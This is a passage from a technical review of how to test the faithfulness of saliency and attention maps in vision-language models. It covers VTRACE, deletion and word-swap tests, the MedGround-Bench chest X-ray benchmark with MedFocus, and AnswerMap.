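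Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, address this with VTRACE. They first build a matrix W, whose entries estimate how much each token contributes directly to each later token. Multiplying W by itself gives the contributions that pass through one intermediate token, and higher powers cover longer paths. VTRACE adds them all:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the weight of longer paths. Suppose a patch contributes 0.05 to the answer directly, and also 0.2 to each of ten intermediate words, each of which contributes 0.2 to the answer. With γ = 1, each indirect path contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The direct path is the strongest single path at 0.05, but all eleven paths together contribute 0.45.

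In one example, the relevant evidence was an officer's cap. Its patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st when the researchers followed the strongest path, and 2nd when they included all paths. Indirect paths also helped in tests of Qwen3-VL-8B on six visual reasoning benchmarks. The researchers restored image patches in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original response became likely again. VTRACE scored 0.631 with indirect paths and 0.578 without them (higher is better).

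These main tests use maps that explain the complete response, and they don't compare those maps with known objects. They show that the highlighted patches matter to the response as a whole, but a map that highlighted every important object for every word could also do well. VTRACE can explain a single word, so a word-swap test is possible. According to Yuan and colleagues, GLIMPSE, a method from 2025, combines gradient-weighted attention over all layers and generated tokens into an explanation of the whole response. Such a combined map has no single target word to swap.

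A swap is also harder to control in a long answer. If the question changes from the dog to the cat, the model writes different reasoning, so different text precedes the final words. Supplying the same reasoning for both questions would remove this difference, but reasoning about the dog would probably make "cat" an unlikely answer. A researcher could instead test the first mention of each animal, which has little reasoning before it, and treat the final answer separately.

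## Telling a faulty map from a model that looks elsewhere

Suppose a model describes a photograph of a harbour and writes "boat", and the map for that word highlights the water instead of the boat. If the model wrote "boat" mainly because of the water, this map is accurate, and one that outlined the boat would misrepresent what the model relied on.

A correct answer doesn't show which region the model used, or whether it used the image at all. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which the text alone predicted a model's output, or the output stayed the same after researchers removed the image. To find out what the model used, a researcher has to change the image and see whether the output changes.

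### The deletion test

A deletion test covers the highlighted region while the text before the target word stays the same. Covering any part of an image can disturb a model, so the result only means something next to the result for random regions of the same size. For a region A and a word w, the effect is

effect(A) = average of p(w | image without B) over random regions B − p(w | image without A)

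The following invented probabilities of "boat" show how the test separates two models that both write the word. The covered areas are equally large.

| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Boat covered | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Part of the water covered | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Random region covered, on average | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In model 1, covering the boat has an effect of 0.58 and covering the water has an effect of 0.02. In model 2, the effects are 0.02 and 0.51. A map that highlights the water is therefore faulty for model 1 and accurate for model 2. The researcher needs to cover both the referent and the highlighted region, because the highlighted region can have an effect even when the referent has a larger one.

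*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) calls for clean tests of this kind on attention heads to use a deterministic output measure, a contrast that cancels the intervention's side effects, and many random baselines matched in depth to the tested heads. For image regions, the equivalent of matching depth is matching size and shape, since one solid block hides more of an object than the same number of scattered cells.

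### MedGround-Bench

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used this idea to build a benchmark. They edited X-rays to find cases in which a model depended on the region that experts had marked, and tested saliency maps only on those cases. The X-rays came from three datasets with expert boxes: ImaGenome, VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR. For each marked finding, the researchers asked "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" and applied three filters:

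1. The model must answer the original question correctly.
2. RadEdit, an image-editing model for X-rays, redraws the marked region without the finding. The model must now change its answer.
3. RadEdit makes two edits outside the marked region, one with the instruction to remove the finding and one to remove any abnormality. The model must keep its answer both times.

The second filter shows that the marked region was necessary for the answer. The third guards against models that change their answer after any edit. Xiong and colleagues ran the filters separately for six open models (two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and MedGemma families) and for two ways of answering. This left 3,940 cases, 1,880 in which the model answered yes or no directly and 2,060 in which it reasoned first.

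Each of the six models received 6,170 questions. Together they gave about 18,100 correct direct answers, of which roughly one in ten passed both editing filters. Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% of the questions remained after filtering. For MedGemma-4B, a model trained on medical data, the figures were 58% and 20%. All the questions concern findings that experts had marked as present, so a model that tends to answer "yes" gets many of them right even if it makes little use of the image.

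Some of the other nine in ten correct answers may also have come from the right part of the image. The edit may have left traces of the finding, or the model may have had enough evidence elsewhere to give the same answer after the edit. Xiong and colleagues also note that the filters may exclude findings that depend on the whole image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. The benchmark therefore covers cases in which one marked region clearly mattered, though the model may have used other regions too.

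### Scores against a whole-image box

The researchers tested 11 attribution methods. For most of them, they kept the pixels above the 90th percentile of a map's non-zero values, drew a box around each connected group and compared up to ten boxes with the expert boxes. Precision is the share of the predicted area that lies inside the expert boxes, and recall is the share of the expert boxes that the prediction covers. The table gives the average percentages for direct answers. MedFocus, in the last row, is the researchers' own method.

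| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDR-CXR | IoU, PadChest-GR | Precision, ImaGenome | Precision, VinDR-CXR | Precision, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 | 48.2 | 11.1 | 31.4 |
| Attention Rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| LRP | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 22.6 | 3.4 | 11.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 39.3 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
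| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 | 44.8 | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 | 44.4 | 9.4 | 25.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 46.4 | 15.1 | 33.9 |
| Asking the model for a box | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Asking for a description, then segmenting | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 | 46.6 | 9.1 | 23.2 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 60.3 | 22.1 | 44.0 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 50.4 | 14.2 | 33.8 |
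| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 64.7 | 16.0 | 41.1 |

Gradient-weighted attention has the highest IoU of the 11 existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. But its recall is at least 99.9% on all three datasets, and its IoU and precision are practically identical. IoU and precision both equal |R|/|B| when the predicted region B contains the expert region R, so these scores are expected if the boxes contain every finding. To contain findings in so many different places, the boxes must cover nearly the whole image. Converting the maps into boxes may be partly responsible, because a thin highlight that runs between opposite corners gets a box as large as the image, and a flat map passes the threshold everywhere.

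This row therefore serves as an approximate whole-image baseline. None of the other ten existing methods beats it on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR. On VinDR-CXR, where the marked regions are much smaller, five of them do. Occlusion scores highest of the five, at 13.6 compared with the baseline's 7.7.

A single fixed threshold might put some methods at a disadvantage, so Xiong and colleagues also tuned the threshold for three of them on 144 other questions. Average IoU rose from 14.0 to 25.3 for the attention head, from 13.2 to 26.4 for Integrated Gradients and from 20.4 to 25.8 for occlusion. These scores are about level with that of gradient-weighted attention, which draws a box around nearly everything and averages 26.3 when weighted by the number of cases in each dataset. Tuning raised the three methods' scores mostly by enlarging their boxes.

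Some methods look better when judged by precision. A randomly placed box has a precision roughly equal to the expert region's share of the image, and gradient-weighted attention scores close to this. Occlusion reaches 1.5 to 2.9 times the random level, so its highlights tend to fall on evidence the model used, though they cover only about 40% of it. Attention Rollout and LRP are well below the random level on every dataset. Their boxes missed the region even where editing had shown that it mattered. This is much stronger evidence of a faulty map than a miss on an unfiltered image would be.

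The result for RISE is hard to interpret because the researchers used only 64 random masks per image. *AnswerMap*, discussed below, gives 4,000 to 8,000 as the usual number.

### MedFocus

MedFocus chooses among named parts of the chest. It starts from a normal X-ray with 11 known regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, and works out where each region lies in the new X-ray by matching the brightness patterns of the two images. A segmentation model then refines the outlines. MedFocus blacks out a box around each region c in turn and adds up the resulting losses over the tokens of the model's original answer:

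Δ_c = Σₜ max(0, log p(yₜ | original image) − log p(yₜ | image without c))

Each probability also depends on the question and the preceding part of the answer. MedFocus repeats this for four pairs of regions, such as both lungs, and reports the region or pair with the largest Δ. If every deletion leaves the answer with more than 75% of its original probability by this measure, MedFocus returns the whole image.

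MedFocus is the only method that beats the approximate whole-image baseline on all three datasets. Its lead is largest on ImaGenome (54.3 against 39.2), which is also the source of its 11 regions. On VinDR-CXR, whose boxes were drawn independently of those regions, it scores only slightly above occlusion (14.9 against 13.6). Its precision is lower than occlusion's on both VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR, so its lead comes from covering more of the marked area.

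Knowledge of anatomy could explain part of this. In the direct mode, MedFocus's answer includes the left lung in 59% to 75% of cases and the right lung in 54% to 74%. Comparing it with a box that always covers both lungs would show how much of the score depends on information about the model. MedFocus also measures nearly the same quantity as the benchmark's second filter, which tests whether changing a region changes the answer. This is a reasonable way to find evidence and suits the benchmark well, but it limits what the benchmark comparison can show about other kinds of map.

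Xiong and colleagues also provide a deletion control. Blacking out the region MedFocus chose reduced the original answer's probability to 0.22 on average, compared with 0.57 for a same-sized box on the opposite side of the image centre. Some difference was inevitable because MedFocus picks the region with the largest effect, but the size of the gap suggests that the choice reflects more than a general reaction to black boxes.

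MedFocus explains a complete answer about one finding, so these results don't show whether its highlighted region would move correctly between two findings on the same X-ray. The benchmark could support this test if an X-ray had two findings that both passed the filters.

### AnswerMap

*AnswerMap* (2026) builds a map by asking the model about pieces of the image. The method cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows each strip on its own and asks whether the queried object is present. It takes the probability of "yes" from the scores of the two possible answers:

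p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The map's score for the cell in row i and column j is the product of the two strips' probabilities:

Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) · pⱼ(column)

In a 2 by 2 grid with a boat at the bottom left, the top and bottom rows might score 0.1 and 0.9, and the left and right columns 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying the row and column scores gives 0.72 for the bottom left cell and at most 0.18 for the others. With a second boat at the top right, all four strips might score 0.9, and all four cells would then score 0.81, including the two without a boat. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. A variant, which also takes 16 questions, multiplies the maps from a 3 by 3 grid and a 5 by 5 grid. AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of the first answer token, so the researchers could also run it on a closed model, GPT-6-sol, through its API.

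The researchers tested the maps in two ways, neither of which uses human annotations. In the agreement test, the model gave coordinates for the object, and the researchers computed the probability that the map ranks the cell at those coordinates above a random one (AUC, where 0.5 is chance). This test used RefCOCOg. In the deletion test, they covered the eight highest-scoring of 64 cells with grey and counted how many correct answers changed. This test used TextVQA, which has questions about writing in photographs, and GQA, which has questions about objects and relations. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

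| Map | Agreement with pointing (AUC) | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, "best layer" | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

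The two-grid variant raised the AUC to 0.853, which the paper rounds to 0.85 in its headline comparison with attention (0.38). It scored 52.3% in the deletion test, about the same as the 8 by 8 version.

The agreement test is narrower than a test of faithfulness. AnswerMap and pointing both measure where the model recognises the object, so they should agree, but neither shows why the model wrote "boat" when given the complete photograph. A model that relied on the water might still answer "no" for a strip of empty water and "yes" for the strip with the boat. The deletion results are more relevant to what the model used.

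### How far behind is attention?

The "best" attention layer has a lower AUC than the last layer, so the researchers can't have chosen it for its AUC. They may have used the correlation between the map's average position and the indicated point, which was 0.22 for the chosen layer and −0.04 for the last. Another layer might therefore have an AUC above 0.380.

Attention also did better on a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, where its AUC of 0.634 was the best among the competing methods the paper reports.

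| Model | AnswerMap, AUC | Best competitor, AUC | AnswerMap, TextVQA answers changed | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.824 | 0.649 (occlusion) | 53.4% | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.823 | 0.634 (attention) | 51.1% | 50.3% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.813 | 0.671 (occlusion) | 45.8% | 45.0% | 7.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.768 | 0.699 (occlusion) | 50.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

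*AnswerMap* attributes a below-chance AUC to attention sinks. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) offers a related explanation, based on 1,800 image-question pairs and four recent models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. It reports that attention gathers disproportionately along the border of the image. Since most subjects are near the centre, a map that is brightest at the border would rank the object's cells below average.

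On deletion, occlusion is within one percentage point of AnswerMap on three of the four models. With at most 400 questions per model, differences this small are well within chance. AnswerMap's clearer advantage is that it needs 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion. Attention does much worse than either method, but its 18.8% on TextVQA is still about twice the rate for random regions. The paper's conclusion that attention fails both tests fits GQA better, where covering the regions attention highlighted changed fewer answers than covering random cells.

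### Controls and the image centre

On a blank image, AnswerMap's AUC was exactly 0.500. This was guaranteed, because all horizontal strips of a uniform image are identical, as are all vertical strips. In the more informative exchanged-image control, the researchers made the map from a different photograph but kept the original pointed location. The AUC fell to between 0.475 and 0.494 on their three datasets, so typical object positions can't account for the agreement.

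A further test reduced each map to one point by averaging the cell positions, weighted by their scores. On RefCOCOg, this point fell inside the object's box in 67.5% of cases for AnswerMap and 40.0% for attention. Attention therefore beat a random point (24.8%) but not the centre of the image (40.5%). Averaging pulls any diffuse map towards the centre, so the result is weak evidence of where attention peaks.

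With Lingshu-7B, a medical model, AnswerMap's point was right in 57.7% of cases, while the model's own point was right in 46.7%. About 30% of the model's replies contained no readable coordinates and counted as misses. Among the readable replies, the model was right about two-thirds of the time, so the format of the replies explains much of AnswerMap's lead.

### Objects that aren't there

The case of the water and the boat is most serious when there is no boat. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 4,006 times that an object was present, and 223 of those answers were wrong. The peak score in AnswerMap's map was higher for a real object than for an absent one with a probability of 0.833, so a low peak is a useful warning that the object may be absent.

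*AnswerMap* describes a hallucinated claim as "anchored nowhere". Its deletion results suggest otherwise:

| Claim that the object is present | Changed after covering the highlighted region | Changed after covering a random region |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.0% | 1.4% |
| Wrong | 69.5% | 11.2% |

Wrong claims are more fragile than correct ones: covering a random region of the image changed them more often. But covering the highlighted region changed wrong claims six times as often as covering a random one. Many of them must therefore have depended on something visible in the highlighted region, as when a classifier mistook a black sheep for a cow.

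### How deletion can mislead

A grey patch in the shape of a boat may still suggest a boat, and a grey patch elsewhere may change the model's answer simply because the image looks unnatural. A simple check is to try several kinds of cover. On TextVQA, blurring the region that AnswerMap highlighted changed 54.0% of answers and greying it out changed 53.4%, so the type of cover hardly mattered there. The choice of random region mattered more. Covering random cells drawn from the whole image changed 8.2% of answers, while covering random cells that avoided every method's highlights changed only 3.3%. The whole-image comparison is stricter because some of its random regions happen to contain evidence.

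Replacing a region's tokens inside the model avoids leaving a visible hole in the image. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) takes the visual tokens over an object at one layer, replaces them with that layer's average visual token and measures the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. It repeats this at every layer and reports the largest drop. Using the average token is meant to keep the model's internal values in their normal range. But the largest of many drops tends to be positive even if each one is only noise, so it needs to be compared with the largest drop from replacing random tokens. In late layers, the information may also have already moved to the text tokens, in which case replacing the visual tokens would have little effect.

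Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. If the boat and the water are each enough for the model to produce the word "boat", covering only one changes little, and an accurate map would fail a deletion test. Covering regions together helps, as MedFocus does with pairs such as the two lungs. It also helps to show each region alone and see whether it is enough, which is close to what AnswerMap does with strips.

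Such cases may be common. According to *AnswerMap*, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input. On some inputs, none of the attended regions is necessary on its own. An average deletion score can hide this variation, because a method with a moderate average may be accurate on half the images and useless on the rest. Researchers should therefore also report how the effects are distributed over images.

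Removing a component shows whether a model can manage without it, but a researcher reading a saliency map usually wants to know whether the model normally uses it. To separate the two, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also copies internal states from a run on one image into a run on another and checks whether the answer changes to match the first image. The paper found that the direct route from the image to the answer was unnecessary for every task it tested, because information stored in the text tokens was enough. A test based only on removal can therefore miss the route the model takes by default.

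AnswerMap's data contain a similar case. The researchers blanked out the whole image to find questions that Qwen3-VL-4B could answer without it. On these questions, covering only the highlighted region changed 22.0% of the answers, compared with 2.4% for random regions. The model evidently used the image when it had one, even though it didn't need it, and what remained visible sometimes led it to a different answer.

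For a single word, the closest equivalent to copying internal states is to replace the object it refers to with a different one. If a researcher replaces the boat in an image with a buoy and the model writes "buoy", the model used that region, even if it would still have written "boat" with the region covered. If it still writes "boat" after the replacement, it probably relied on the surroundings.

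### The right region and the wrong answer

A map can also accurately show where the model looked and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deep layers often focus on the correct evidence even when the model answers wrongly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where attention falls on the target region but the text gives it a wrong attribute. If the model calls a blue boat red, a highlight on the boat doesn't explain why the colour is wrong.

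Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the related belief that sharply focused attention is a sign of a trustworthy answer. They used LLaVA 1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, all pre-2025 models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each answer, they measured the entropy of the attention map and counted its separate clusters. Across 3,090 cases, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of clusters, and both confidence intervals included zero. A classifier trained on 11 features of the attention maps predicted correctness with 52% to 55% accuracy. A more elaborate classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA 1.5 reached an AUROC of 0.725, so attention contains some information about correctness, but not in a form a viewer could see in a heat map. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026),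 a companion paper, repeats the main findings, so it isn't independent confirmation.

These measures describe only the shape of the map. A compact highlight counts as equally focused whether it falls on the right object or the wrong one, so the study doesn't show whether attention to the referent predicts a correct answer.

Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on LLaVA 1.5 and 11.3 points on PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features. The main text gives no result for masking a random 30% of patches, which weakens this evidence, because losing that much of an image could lower accuracy wherever the patches lie.

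*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) includes that comparison for a model trained with a component that selects image regions during reasoning. On V* Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, masking the regions with the most attention from this component lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it to 77.7%. Attention can therefore clearly pass a deletion test when the model has been trained to use it to select evidence. However, the result comes from the method's own developers, and the benchmark is an easy case for deletion because small details leave little redundant evidence.

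### Reading the results together

The table combines a check against the referent, a word swap and a deletion test. "Hit" means the map for the target word highlights its referent, and "moves" means the highlight clearly changes when a second word replaces the first. "Deletion matters" means covering the highlighted region lowers the target word's probability more than covering random regions. Each reading is the most likely one for a model that names both objects correctly, and the last column gives a check that could overturn it.

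| Referent | Word swap | Deletion | Likeliest reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Moves | Matters | The map shows evidence that the model used for this word | Cover the surroundings to find evidence the map left out |
| Hit | Moves | Doesn't matter | The model has redundant evidence, or it encodes the object there without using it | Show the region alone, or replace the object with another |
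| Hit | Doesn't move | Matters | The region affects the output, but the map isn't specific to the word | Compare the effect of the same deletion on both words |
| Hit | Doesn't move | Doesn't matter | The map follows a striking or central object, and the hit is a coincidence | Compare with a centre-fixed map and a randomised model |
| Missed | Moves | Matters | The model used context or another object, as with the water and the boat | Cover the referent and compare the two effects |
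| Missed | Moves | Doesn't matter | The method responds to the word but puts the highlight in the wrong place | Repeat the map for the same word to measure noise |
| Missed | Doesn't move | Matters | Both words depend on a shared region, such as a desk for "keyboard" and "mouse" | Try a word that has no connection with that region |
| Missed | Doesn't move | Doesn't matter | The map shows a fixed pattern such as an attention sink, or the model answered from the text | Blank out the whole image and see whether the answer changes |
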